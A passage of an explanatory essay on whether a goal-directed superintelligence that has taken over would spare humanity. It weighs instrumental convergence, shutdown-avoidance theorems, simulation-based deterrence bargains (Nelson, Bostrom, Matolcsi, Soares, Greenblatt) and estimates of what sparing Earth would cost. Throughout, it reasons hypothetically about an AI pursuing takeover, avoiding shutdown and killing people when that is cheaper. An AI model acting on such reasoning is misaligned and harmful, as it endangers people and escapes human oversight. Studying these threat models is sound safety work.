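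Sia also tends to favour choices that lead to more choices later. If Sia can take today's prize or wait and choose from a hundred others, the best prize is probably among the others, so Sia probably waits. In many simple decisions, Sia is more likely than not to keep its present desires. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better technology, better thinking or more resources.

It is hard to say whether these biases make human extinction more likely. A world without humans might be more predictable, but a plan to kill them depends on how they respond, which is difficult to predict. Humans might threaten Sia's future choices, but like other thinking beings they also force it to make decisions, so a future without them might contain fewer choices. Even a real bias towards extinction can leave its probability tiny. Gallow points out that people asked for a number up to a billion are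 more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either.

A reader of the draft that Gallow posted online objected that comparing single plans misses what happens with whole classes of plans. Gallow had told this reader that one bias favors plans for gaining power, because there are more of them, while another counts against them, because they leave more to chance, and that it was hard to know which was stronger. The reader proposed a case in which neither bias applies, since every outcome is certain and better technology doesn't change the number of options. One plan might make a million small changes, while another first improves Sia's technology and then makes 999,999 changes that are ten times larger. Sia is equally likely to prefer either plan, but its best plan overall could still nearly always begin by improving technology, if enough of the plans do.

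If few of the available plans spare humans, the best plan may be unlikely to be one of them. Suppose Sia, a goal-directed AI, has 1,000 plans, only ten of which keep humans alive, and each plan is equally likely to be the best. Each of the ten has an even chance of being better than any given one of the other plans, but the chance that the best plan keeps humans alive is 1%.

However, this result depends on how plans are counted. If someone split each of the ten plans that spare humans into a thousand versions that differed only in what people ate for breakfast, the same calculation would give humans a 91% chance of survival. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a similar problem for a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, on which most goals favour avoiding shutdown because shutdown leaves an agent with only one possible state. Thorstad replaces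 shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. One could accept that conclusion and make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. Alternatively, one could argue that a clever agent would see little difference between Dreamland and being switched off, but that would mean the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

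Other readers of Gallow's draft objected to the random desires. An agent that likes one world will probably like a nearly identical world about as much, so knowing how much it values one world should help predict how much it values others. The paperclip maximiser is an extreme case, because it values any two worlds equally if they contain the same number of paperclips. The Arbital entry on instrumental convergence makes its claim about most "compactly describable goals", such as making paperclips or diamonds. A goal that assigns a separate random value to every possible world would almost never have a short description. Gallow and Yudkowsky are therefore largely discussing different agents, and Gallow's results do not weaken premise 3 for a paperclip maximiser.

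Thorstad's further objection also depends on the agent's goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many things, but Thorstad wouldn't necessarily rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because fairness and other people's welfare matter too. An AI that wanted several things might refuse to kill humans for a similar reason, but the paperclip maximiser has no other value that could stop it.

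When the reader's goals are unknown, Gallow's results weaken the plea as much as they weaken the prediction that the reader will kill everyone. A writer who doesn't know what Sia wants can't know whether living humans would help Sia get it, and whatever a letter promises is as likely to put Sia off as to attract it. Gallow proves that each of *n* available acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, but that minimum falls from 25% with three acts to less than one in 500,000 with twenty. Miller and colleagues try to get around the problem by writing different reasons for many possible readers. Each reason can work only on readers whose goals it fits, and only if sparing humans serves those goals better than anything those readers could do without humans.

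## The case for a bargain: rewards from simulators, aliens or other worlds

The paperclip maximiser would spare humans if somebody gave it enough paperclips in return. The humans in its power can't bargain with it, because it could take whatever they offered. In 2007, Rolf Nelson suggested that the reward could come instead from a future where people had built a safe AI and had plenty to spare.

Nelson imagined that in 2040 either a friendly AI arrives and all is well, or a rogue AI is about to turn the Earth into computers because it wants only to complete some calculation to 400 decimal places. People can promise today that if the friendly AI arrives, they will ask it to build a copy of the rogue AI and show the copy exactly what the rogue AI would have seen. They will let the copy finish its calculation if it becomes friendly, but switch it off before it finishes if it tries to destroy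 humanity. A real rogue AI that has read about this promise can't be sure that it isn't the copy, so the promise might deter it.

### An AI that might be a copy

Nelson's blog, which includes *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), presents a puzzle with numbers. Alice and Bob each offer to build a friendly AI. Alice would succeed, but Bob would build a reward-seeking machine by mistake. Nobody else can tell which of them is competent, so they toss a coin for the job. Bob's machine would get a reward of 1 for taking over without regard for anyone, and 0.999 for taking over but leaving people free. Before the toss, Alice announces that if she wins, her AI will run a copy of Bob's machine and cut off its reward unless it leaves people free.

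Let *p* be the probability that the machine assigns to being Alice's copy. Leaving people alone earns it 0.999 either way, while harming them earns 1 − *p* on average, so it leaves them alone if *p* is greater than 0.001. Nelson's machine halves an explanation's probability for each extra binary digit in its length. The explanation in which it is a copy could therefore be almost ten digits longer than the one in which it is real, and the machine would still leave people alone.

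The threshold is so low because the machine's reward can't rise above 1, which leaves it almost nothing to gain by harming people. Nelson later saw that other goals would be harder to satisfy. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012) describes an AI that values every further share of the cosmos equally. If even the smallest concession would require such an AI to give up a substantial amount of what it values, people may be unable to offer enough in return. The same list includes an AI that ignores all coercion as a matter of policy, and one that finds other simulation arguments more convincing. It also points out that humans never change their behaviour when they hear such arguments, and that other powerful minds may not either.

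The philosopher Adam Elga had already discussed a human version in 2004. In it, Dr Evil learns that somebody has made a perfect duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr Evil should surrender, since he might be the duplicate, but Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with this. In the post, Nelson guesses that Elga would not really give in.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes *anthropic capture*, in which an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation tries to do what its simulators would reward. His paper *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (December 2014) proposes using *acausal trade*, a bargain between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other would do. The designers of an AI would give it a mild extra wish, that distant alien AIs should each build a "cookie", an object that takes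 few resources to make, such as a particular one-megabyte file. The AI can't build the cookies itself, so it has a reason to do favours for distant AIs that would build them in return. Some of those AIs might want it to look after the people who made it.

Suppose the AI's score is *U*₁(1 + 0.1*U*₂), where *U*₁ is the number of paperclips it makes and *U*₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that build a cookie. Getting 1% of them to build one multiplies the score by 1.001. An AI that controls 10¹¹ galaxies would give up almost 100 million of them for that increase. (Bostrom writes a billion, which seems to be a slip.) Bostrom then supposes that the aliens capture only 1% of this gain, that only 1% of them care about humans at all, and that this concern gets only 1% of the weight in their decisions. Humans would still get about a hundred galaxies, or a thousand using Bostrom's figure.

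A very weak desire in the AI could therefore save humanity, but its designers have to build it in. Bostrom suspects that a plain paperclip maximiser might see no benefit in acausal trade, perhaps because it values only the paperclips it makes itself or because it dismisses far-fetched hypotheses. A plea made after the AI's goal is in place comes too late to add a desire for cookies.

### Ten planets for one

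David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, argues that even a plain maximiser would take a good enough offer. The scheme has five steps:

1. Somewhere, a civilisation like ours builds a safe superintelligence and settles a large part of the universe.
2. It spends a small fraction of its resources simulating societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations have to fool an AI that is only just able to take over its world. If computers can't manage this, the civilisation can use real planets and watch them closely.
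3. It waits until an AI takes over one of the simulated worlds.
4. The AI passes the test if it prevents other dangerous AIs, leaves humans unharmed, and rewrites its own code so that it will leave them free on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.
5. An AI that passes gets ten planets in the real universe. An AI that fails gets, at best, a computer to run on.

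An AI that takes over our world can't tell whether it is in one of these tests. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to being in one. If it spares humans, it gains ten planets in a test and loses one planet, the Earth, in *base reality*, the world that is not itself a simulation. It complies if

10*p* > 1 − *p*

which means that *p* has to exceed 1/11, or about 9%. At 20%, sparing humans gains 2 planets on average and loses 0.8. At 5%, it gains only half a planet and loses 0.95, so the AI kills everyone. If the AI also thinks there is only an even chance that the simulators will keep their word, the average prize falls to five planets and the threshold rises to 1/6.

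The rewriting in step 4 matters because, as the AI spreads through space, it will find it less and less plausible that anyone would simulate so much. Once *p* fell below 1/11, an AI that had not changed its code would come back to take the Earth. Learning before acting usually helps a maximiser, but here any attempt to test whether the world is real counts as failing, so the AI might lose ten planets by investigating first.

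Matolcsi also sets a scale of rewards, to address the worry that the AI would keep a few miserable captives. The AI gets the full ten planets for leaving people alone, with deductions for anyone it kills while taking over. It gets two planets for keeping some population alive and free, or for killing everyone but running their uploaded minds in a good virtual world. It could earn ten more by improving Earth in ways the inhabitants accept. Soares objects that people don't know how to specify what they want from an AI. Matolcsi answers that the AI only has to guess what the simulators would reward, much as it learned to guess what its trainers would reward. But even ten planets can't prevent a violent takeover, because the deduction would be negligible to an AI that could win the race for the universe by destroying a country with nuclear weapons.

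### Paying for worlds instead of copies

A successful civilisation could run a million of these tests, and an AI that counted copies of itself would conclude that it was almost certainly in one. Several readers told Matolcsi that the number of copies is irrelevant to a paperclip maximiser, whose goal is real paperclips, whichever copy earns them.

They had in mind an agent that follows *logical decision theory*. This is a family of theories on which an agent chooses as if settling the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. The original and all the copies run the same procedure on the same evidence, so they either all spare humans or all kill them. The agent therefore compares two policies across all the worlds where it might be. Let *w* be the weight of the worlds where humans succeed, 1 − *w* the weight of the worlds where the agent takes over, and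 *P* the total number of planets that humans pay in each world where they succeed. A policy of sparing humans yields more paperclips if

*wP* > 1 − *w*

For a given total reward, the number of copies doesn't affect the AI's choice. Suppose *w* is 1% and the survivors have ten planets to give away. If they run a million tests, an AI in this position has about a 99.99% chance of being in one, but each copy's prize is only a hundred-thousandth of a planet. The policy of sparing humans gains 0.1 planets on average and loses 0.99, so the AI kills everyone. To change its choice, the survivors would have to give away more than 99 planets in total.

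Matolcsi accepts this for a perfect maximiser. He still proposes a large number of simulations because the first AI to take over might reason more like a person and be impressed by the thought that it is probably in a test. Simulations may also be the only way for the survivors to learn which AIs would spare humans.

Soares also objected that the survivors don't know what the AI in another world wants, which could as easily be giant gold obelisks as paperclips. Matolcsi answers that this uncertainty cancels out. Suppose humans succeed in half of all worlds, and the AIs in the other half are evenly divided among 100 different goals. The survivors simulate AIs at random, so paperclip maximisers receive 1% of the planets the survivors hand over. But paperclip maximisers also control only 1% of the worlds where humans failed, so they have only 1% of the planets to give up. They therefore still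 break even if they receive one planet for each planet they give up.

This works only if the survivors guess roughly the right range of goals. If they spread their rewards over a million times as many goals as ever arise, each planet they save will require a million times as much in rewards. Soares thinks they would do something like this, and that the AI would know it. Like Nelson's machine, the AI would prefer short explanations, and "I am in the real world" is much shorter than "I am in one particular simulation out of an astronomical number that somebody could have run". Matolcsi replies that a young AI is just as ignorant as the survivors about which goals really arise, so finding that it wants paperclips gives it no evidence about whether it is in the real world. That seems right for an AI in the first days after a takeover, but less so after it has had centuries to study physics.

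### What makes an agent cooperate

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the main case against such bargains. He was answering people who thought that a paperclip maximiser with a sophisticated decision theory would leave humanity a few stars out of a general habit of cooperation.

He started from Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. Box B holds $1,000. Box A holds $1 million only if a predictor expects the agent to take box A alone. An agent with a logical decision theory takes only box A, provided the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. (At exactly that accuracy the two choices are worth the same, since 0.5005 × $1,000,000 = 0.4995 × $1,000,000 + $1,000.) If the predictor instead fills box A whatever it expects, the agent's choice makes no difference to what is in the boxes, so it takes both, just as it would betray a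 rock with the word "cooperate" painted on it.

Soares argued that people bargaining with an AI would be in the position of the rock. If they had locked a maximiser in a box, it might promise them half the universe for letting it out. Suppose they studied its code, didn't fully understand it, and decided there was a 50% chance that it was honest. Opening the box would then be worth a quarter of the universe on average, so they would open it. But they would also open it for a traitor that looked the same to them, and the traitor would get twice as many paperclips. The AI would do better by being honest only if they understood its mind well enough to tell the difference, and people who understood minds that well could probably build a safe AI and would not need the bargain.

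This is a strong objection to a deal made by the humans in the AI's power. It is much weaker against Matolcsi's scheme, where the people rewarding the AI have a superintelligence to help them and don't give the reward until they have seen what the AI does. The reward therefore depends on the AI's choice, and the humans in its power don't have to verify anything.

Soares also considered a plan in which the AI gives humans half the universe and they use some of it to reward copies of the AI. If they return 1% of the universe, the AI ends up with 51%, when it could have kept 100%. Matolcsi agrees that this fails, because humans would only be returning part of what the AI gave them, so in his scheme the reward comes from worlds where humans won on their own.

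Soares then asked why simulators would reward kindness to humans, when they might just as well reward an AI for pursuing its own goals efficiently or for making corkscrews. Matolcsi thinks an AI wondering who would simulate Earth at this point in its history would think first of Earth's own descendants, and that the human-friendly ones have at least as much reason to run such simulations as any others.

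Even if he is right about which simulators are likeliest, the others still count. Let *r* be the probability that the AI is in a simulation whose owners pay ten planets for killing humans. It then spares them only if

10(*p* − *r*) > 1 − *p* − *r*

If *p* is 20% and *r* is 5%, the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 0.75, so humans live. If *r* rises to 15%, the left side falls to 0.5 and the right side to 0.65, so humans die, even though the AI still thinks friendly simulators are the most likely kind. Nobody has a good way to estimate *p* or *r*. Nelson warned in a 2012 list that if other simulation arguments outweigh this one, people will be unable to predict what the AI does, let alone influence it.

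### Offers and threats

Nelson called the idea deterrence, which suggests a threat. Whether it is a threat depends on how well off the agent would have been if the other party had left it alone. An offer makes the agent better off than that if it complies, and no worse off if it refuses. A threat makes the agent worse off than that if it refuses, and usually leaves whoever carries it out worse off too.

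The distinction matters because an agent that gives in to threats will attract more of them. Soares expects an agent with a logical decision theory to refuse as a matter of policy, even when refusing leaves it worse off. Anyone threatening it would have to be willing to carry out the punishment while knowing in advance that it would change nothing. The agent will refuse people who make a threat because it might work, since it can see that they would not bother if threats never worked.

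Matolcsi's scheme is an offer to a paperclip maximiser. The worlds where humans succeed would otherwise contain hardly any paperclips. Under the scheme, they contain ten planets' worth if the agent complies, and no fewer than before if it refuses.

The answer is less clear for an AI that cares about its own survival. Matolcsi would set stricter terms for that kind of AI because it gains so little from one more planet. The simulators would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a new AI that shares human values. It would have a 50% chance of surviving if it only spared the humans, and at most a 25% chance if it refused to cooperate. He keeps the last figure above zero because he wants every AI to be better off for having existed, partly on moral grounds and partly so that the arrangement doesn't count as a threat.

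The simulators' offer might still count as a threat. Suppose there are 99 test copies of each real AI, and a real AI that refuses would certainly survive. The average chance of survival across all 100 is then about 26%. Without the copies, it would have been 100%. An AI that cares about this average is worse off because of the simulators, and by Soares's reasoning it should ignore them. An AI that values giving each additional copy some chance of survival would see the same terms as generous. A February 2026 post that links to Matolcsi's discusses whether reward-seeking AIs would respond to distant incentives. For such an AI, the calculation looks more like Nelson's, where a one-in-a-thousand chance was enough.

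### Seventy-five coincidences

The reward also depends on *w*, and Soares thinks *w* could be tiny. He and Matolcsi both assume the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, and some branches have more weight than others. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of building safe AI doesn't have to think that humanity succeeds in 20% of the branches that start from today. People can be unsure about a distant digit of pi even though it is the same in every branch. Soares guesses that the outcome is similarly fixed, and that people don't know yet what it is.

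He imagined a world that is "75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from victory". The branches where all 75 go well have a weight of 1/2⁷⁵, so survivors would have to give up 2⁷⁵ planets, or about 3.8 × 10²², for each one they saved. If each galaxy has about 100 billion stars, Bostrom's 10¹¹ galaxies contain roughly 10²² stars. To save one star, the survivors would need almost four times as many stars as they had.

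The survivors would have to give up much less for the Earth alone, which has about 1/330,000 of the Sun's mass. If the AI cares only about matter, they would have to offer around a million galaxies, or one hundred-thousandth of everything they own. They could just about manage that, but they could not offer enough if humans needed to keep the Sun as well, or if sparing humans delayed the AI's expansion by even a year.

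Matolcsi asked why the count should start from today, since many more futures were open two hundred years ago and people in a branch that split off then might still want to help. Soares replied that if the branches split recently, hardly any survivors exist to reward the AI. Going further back adds survivors, but they also have a huge number of other doomed populations to save and no particular reason to start with ours.

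The two then argued about how quickly chance events add up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, sided with Matolcsi, using Soares's own career as an example. If Soares's existence makes an AI takeover less likely by only one in 10 billion, then a little quantum luck about 35 years ago could change the odds by at least that much, because his birth depended on it. Over ten years, luck might decide whether he catches an illness and misses a week of work, which on the same assumptions would change the odds by about one in 10 trillion. Both figures are far greater than 1/2⁷⁵.

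| Weight of worlds where humans succeed | Planets needed to save one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 11 | 10 |
| 1 in 10 billion | about 10 billion |
| 1 in 10 trillion | about 10 trillion |
| 1 in 2⁷⁵ | about 38 billion trillion |

Soares accepted that 75 lucky events would very likely be enough if they started 50 years ago, since they could change who was born. His best guess was that they would not be enough if they started today, though he said he hadn't thought about it in detail. He thought it was clearly too late for people who can already hear the AI's factories approaching.

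Greenblatt admitted that his argument was a little messy, and it has an important weakness. His figure of one in 10 billion averages over everything that might be true about AI. Soares's work could make a great difference if building a safe AI is fairly hard, but none if it is far beyond human ability. An AI that has taken over exists in a world where people failed, and it might be able to work out that they never had a chance. Still, Soares chose the number 75 as an illustration, and neither side has any real way to measure the right one.

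Greenblatt has another argument, which doesn't require anyone to know how likely their own world is to fail. Civilisations that are still unsure whether they will succeed could all benefit from an insurance scheme in which the successful ones spend a small part of their wealth saving the others. An agent with a suitable decision theory would honour the scheme even after learning that its own civilisation had succeeded. Greenblatt guesses that even if the facts about AI are very bad, more than 0.1% of the civilisations that now look about as competent as ours would keep control. At 0.1%, saving one planet would take 999 planets, which is a tiny share of a galaxy.

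Soares compared this to a lifelong smoker with a visible tumour who applies for cancer insurance. Greenblatt answered that the smoker could have joined the insurance pool at the age of ten. Soares still doubted that competent civilisations would want such partners, and thought the failures might be so closely linked that nearly everyone in the pool would fail together. A May 2025 post that links to Matolcsi's discusses whether civilisations should choose their approach to AI at random, if one survivor can rescue others. If every civilisation in our position makes the same decision about AI, they may all die of it, but if each chooses at random between several approaches, some would probably survive and could rescue the rest.

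### Would the survivors pay?

Wei Dai, who developed one of the logical decision theories, objected that nothing people do today can bind their descendants. A child might promise to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, and the adult would ignore it. Matolcsi replied that the adult might well keep the promise if it covered only one part in a hundred million of the fortune. He wants to commit himself now because he fears he will change his mind later. A million years after surviving, with his friends all safe, he might decide that it was better to fill ten planets with happy people than to spend them on rescuing strangers in other worlds. Wei Dai thought this was why the promise was worth so little, since future people may value every planet as much as the last and would mind losing even a tiny share.

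Another reader wrote that "two can play this game". An AI that has wiped out humanity could run its own simulations, in which young AIs prosper by ignoring humans. Suppose humans win a tenth of all worlds and run 1,000 tests in each. If the AI runs 11,000 simulations in each of its own worlds, only about 1% of the simulated young AIs are in tests run by humans. Matolcsi answered that running simulations takes few resources compared with providing the prizes. Some humans would gladly give up far more than one planet to save the Earth, but an AI that values all planets equally would not, so he expects humans to outbid it. For a paperclip maximiser that compares policies, the counter-simulations achieve nothing, because it would be rewarding its younger copies with paperclips that it was going to make regardless.

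The same reader argued more convincingly that humans with only a small chance of winning a fight for the universe should expect to negotiate only a similarly small share of it, and that simulations don't change this. Greenblatt agreed but thought a very small share would be enough, perhaps one part in 100 million. He guessed that evolved life controls about half of all resources, and that many evolved species would give up some of theirs to save others from extermination. Even if the true fraction were one in a thousand, he thought they would still have enough to prevent the worst of the killing.

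Soares replied that surviving humans would have to compete with offers from others. An AI in another failed world might offer to make two planets' worth of paperclips in exchange for one planet's worth of staples, and the survivors would have to beat that offer too. By the end of the exchange, he allowed that someone might trade for humanity's survival, but he thought kind aliens were more likely to do so than humans in luckier branches.

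### Aliens

Aliens in our own universe could influence a maximiser without any simulation. Bostrom suggests in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that galactic civilisations, simulators, superintelligences or divine beings might already exist and make up a "cosmic host". An AI that expected to meet such beings might spare its makers to show that it can be trusted, as some of the letters urge.

Sparing humans would signal trustworthiness to aliens only if a trustworthy AI would do it and a treacherous one wouldn't. Suppose the aliens' trust is worth 1,000 planets and sparing humans means giving up one. A treacherous AI would give up one planet to gain 1,000, so the aliens would learn nothing from finding humans alive, though they might still be suspicious of an AI that hadn't made so small a sacrifice. If sparing humans meant giving up much more, a trustworthy AI would look for an easier way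 to prove itself. For example, it could let the aliens inspect its code or leave them something valuable as security. This would also give them more direct evidence of how it will treat them than its treatment of a much weaker species does.

Soares doubts that aliens would count killing humans as a betrayal. He thinks the humans never made their own behaviour depend on the AI's, so they were like the rock with "cooperate" painted on it, and most other powerful agents would have exploited them too. Aliens who care about weaker species might disagree, but they would have to offer the AI enough to make sparing humans worthwhile. The AI may also have to wait a long time for any reward, since Matolcsi estimates that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away.

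Aliens could also buy humans from the AI, which Soares thinks is more likely than any of the bargains with other worlds. The AI could kill everyone but keep scans of their brains, as one of the letters asks, in case it later met someone who would pay for them. Soares hopes that humans would be such buyers themselves if they ever reached the stars, and would offer a star to any AI that had kept copies of the species that built it.

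The AI has much less reason to keep anyone alive than to store records of their minds. In the earlier example, a planet yields 1,000 paperclips without humans and 900 with them, and storing everyone's mind costs one. Suppose there is a 1% chance that aliens will pay 1,000 for the records. Killing everyone and storing their minds then yields 1,009 on average. Keeping everyone alive would yield more only if the aliens would pay over 10,900 for a living population, more than ten times what they would pay for the records. Soares expects that many buyers would want human minds for purposes of their own, which might not be kind, and he thinks it is fair to describe the whole outcome as the AI killing everyone.

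## How much sparing humans would cost, and to which goals the cost matters

Anyone trading for humanity's survival, whether an alien or a simulator, has to offer the agent more than it loses by sparing humans. That loss is *c* in the sparing condition, and in the invented example it was a tenth of a planet's resources. Published estimates are usually billions of times smaller, but they don't all count the same losses. Some count only the matter in human bodies, while others count a habitat, the whole Earth with its sunlight, or the time and safety that the agent gives up.

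### Bodies, a habitat and a planet

At 70 kilograms each, 7.5 billion people contain about 525 million tonnes of matter. Turchin estimates that this is 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the mass of the Sun's planets, or one part in five quadrillion. The arithmetic is right, but people also need somewhere to live, so an agent that left them only the atoms in their bodies would kill them.

Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* allows ten tonnes of material per person, so a space station for all of humanity would weigh about 100 billion tonnes. The Earth weighs 6 × 10²¹ tonnes, which Turchin counts as half of the easily accessible solid matter in the inner solar system. The station would therefore use about one part in 120 billion of that matter, which agrees with his figure of less than one in 10¹¹. He calls this the price of human atoms, although human bodies weigh about 190 times less than the station would.

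Turchin's estimate of ten tonnes per person is harder to defend. He puts the International Space Station at 300 tonnes for six people, or 50 tonnes each, and that station gets its food from Earth. At 50 tonnes per person, the share rises to about one in 24 billion. Turchin assumes that an AI could build more efficiently, which is plausible. Even if his estimate were a thousand times too low, the station for humans would use less than one part in 100 million.

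Keeping the Earth would take far more resources than keeping a habitat. If the Earth holds half of the accessible solid matter, an agent in a hurry to build would give up half of its material by sparing it. Turchin concedes that the planet is doomed in that case, and that even a benevolent AI might be in such a hurry. He hopes that the Earth's strong gravity would make asteroids a better place to mine. In the letter, he also asks the AI to devote a millionth of everything it owns to behaving benevolently, which is 100,000 times what he estimates the habitat would need.

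To show that sparing humans is worthwhile, Turchin needs a benefit to set against these costs. He writes that it is safe to assume humans are worth 1% of all the resources available to any future AI. He lists possible uses for humans but doesn't calculate what any would be worth. For an agent that could reach 20 billion galaxies, 1% would be 200 million galaxies, and it is hard to think of anything people could do for it that would be worth that much. The same part of the *Message* calls human usefulness "small and speculative". Turchin's argument would still work if humans were worth far less than 1%, but he would need evidence that they are worth something to the AI, and the small cost of sparing them doesn't provide it.

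### A hole in the Dyson shell

Some people, like those whom Benson-Tilsen and Soares answered, hope that a superintelligence with a whole solar system to use would leave the Earth alone even if it gained nothing by doing so. Yudkowsky answered them in a 2024 thread that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) republished as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He imagines a Dyson shell, a structure around the Sun that captures all its light. The superintelligence would have to leave a hole in the shell to keep the Earth lit.

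The share of light lost is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as its orbit. With *r* for the Earth's radius and *d* for its distance from the Sun, that is

π*r*² / 4π*d*² = *r*² / 4*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to spare humans to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of $170 billion. Arnault can easily afford $77, but his wealth gives him no reason to spend it on something he doesn't want. If he made $77 gifts at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more possible gifts than that.

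An agent that did care about people could keep them alive on much less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. On Arnault's scale, that is about a thirtieth of a cent. Yudkowsky concludes that the size of the solar system hardly matters, because an AI that cared about people could feed them with a tiny fraction of the Earth's own sunlight, and an AI that didn't care would want even that fraction for other uses.

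Readers of the LessWrong version, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, objected to the analogy with the billionaire Bernard Arnault. One pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, so anyone who predicted that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another proposed a different analogy, in which Arnault seizes a company you founded that made $77 a year, builds it into one that makes $170 billion a year, and you ask him for $77 a year so that you don't starve. This reader expected the real Arnault to agree. A third compared the Earth to a national park, which people leave alone although they could build cities on it. Sceptics replied that parks mostly occupy land of low value, and that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen himself.

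These examples are good evidence that rich humans give up small amounts for things they care about a little. The paperclip maximiser doesn't care about people at all, so Yudkowsky's comparison still holds for it. Several readers complained that he had ignored a better argument, that a real AI might care about people slightly. But he was disputing only the inference from "the solar system is large" to "it will leave us alone", and he seems to be right about that.

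Other comments argue that the cost would be smaller or larger. An agent that reached other stars would lose a far smaller share of its eventual income, perhaps by a factor of 10²⁰. But a hole in the shell would not be enough to keep the Earth habitable, because the shell would give off waste heat. Unless the agent redirected that heat, the Earth would receive its normal sunlight plus a similar amount of infrared. The agent might also want the Sun's matter. Taylor's *On Eating the Sun* (2025) points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of the Earth. An agent that left the Sun shining would forgo far more matter than the Earth contains, so it would do better to move people into a station with lamps.

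### Three galaxies a year

For an agent that plans to spread through space, time is much more valuable than local matter, because the expansion of space is accelerating and distant galaxies keep passing permanently out of reach. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) estimates that a civilisation leaving now at close to the speed of light could reach about 20 billion galaxies. That region has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year per year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the yearly loss is about 3 parts in 16.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one in 5 billion. That is about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second.

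Freethink's *94% of the universe's galaxies are permanently beyond our reach* gives a lower figure of 160 billion stars a year, enough for one large galaxy. Ord's estimate of the number of reachable stars is very uncertain and implies a loss of between 200 billion and 20 trillion stars a year, so Freethink's figure is not far below his range.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt says he thinks sparing humans would probably delay the agent by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. In the LessWrong debate that followed, he described how the agent might build up its industry at full speed until it could make shelters, pause for as long as it took to move everyone into them, and then continue. Without the pause, its factories might boil the oceans while people were still outside. Keeping the Earth habitable by doing more of the building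 in space would take longer, but he still expects a delay of less than three years, and probably less than one. Scanning people's brains and running the copies might use only a trillionth of all resources, which is about what the agent would lose from two days of delay at Ord's rate.

The next table compares these costs on one scale, assuming 10²² reachable stars (the middle of Ord's range) with an average mass half that of the Sun.

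| What the agent gives up | Share of everything it could reach |
|---|---|
| The matter in human bodies | 5 × 10⁻⁴¹ |
| A habitat of 100 billion tonnes | 10⁻³⁸ |
| The Earth | 6 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| The Sun | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| One month | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| One year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The agent would lose far less by giving humans a star of their own later than by waiting a month for them at the start. The loss from building them a habitat also comes mainly from delay, not from the material used. Suppose the agent needs 30 years to turn the planets into spaceships, and a roomier station, at 70 tonnes a person, uses 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the material. The agent then finishes about a fifth of a millisecond late. In that time roughly one more star passes out of reach, and a typical star has about two quadrillion times the mass of the station.

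Some agents would lose much more from a delay. If an agent discounts the future by 5% a year, a month's wait lowers the value of everything it will ever make by about 0.4%. Greenblatt allows for such "impatient" AIs but thinks they would also be less interested in taking over and more willing to make deals. An AI racing against others could lose most of the solar system by pausing for a month. Aliens would also increase the loss. If expanding civilisations start out about a billion light years apart, a year's delay could lose roughly one part in 300 million, because others would reach some galaxies first. Ord's figure also depends on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating.

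### Why almost free is not free

An AI has a *linear goal* if it values each further unit of resources as much as the last. The paperclip maximiser has such a goal, so it won't ignore a small loss. A billionth of 20 billion galaxies is 20 galaxies, which is enough matter for a great many paperclips.

Suppose that sparing humans costs one billionth of everything, the equivalent of five years' delay at Ord's rate. Let *p* be the chance that sparing them brings some reward, and let *G* be the size of that reward as a share of everything the agent could otherwise have. The agent spares them if

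*pG* > 10⁻⁹

| Possible reward for sparing humans | Probability the agent needs |
|---|---|
| As much again as everything it could otherwise have | More than 1 in a billion |
| 1% of that | More than 1 in 10 million |
| A millionth of that | More than 1 in 1,000 |
| One galaxy | No probability is high enough |

In the case shown in the last row, a modest prize would not be enough. The agent would turn down a guaranteed galaxy because it would have to give up 20 galaxies to get it. Matolcsi's offer of ten planets would make up for the loss of the Earth, but not for even one second's delay, during which thousands of stars pass out of reach.

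The first row looks much more hopeful, since it is easy to think of a reason for sparing humans that has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of being right. But reasons for killing them count too, as they did with Turchin's forty arguments. Let *s* be the chance that the agent loses everything because humans are still alive, for instance because they build a rival. The condition becomes, very nearly,

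*pG* > 10⁻⁹ + *s*

If *s* is one in a million, the reward has to be about a thousand times as large, or as likely, as before. When resources matter this little, the decision depends instead on whether living humans are more likely to help the agent or to harm it. Turchin accepts this for a young AI. He guesses that being switched off would be a billion times worse for it than losing the use of human atoms.

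### Goals that need only so much

With a *saturating goal*, further resources are worth less and less, or nothing past some point. Suppose an agent with *N* stars gets a score of *N*/(*N* + 1). One star gives it 0.5, a thousand stars give it 0.999, and it can never reach 1. If it has 10²² stars and loses a billionth of them, its score falls by only about 10⁻³¹. It could let humans keep the Earth, or a whole galaxy, and hardly be worse off.

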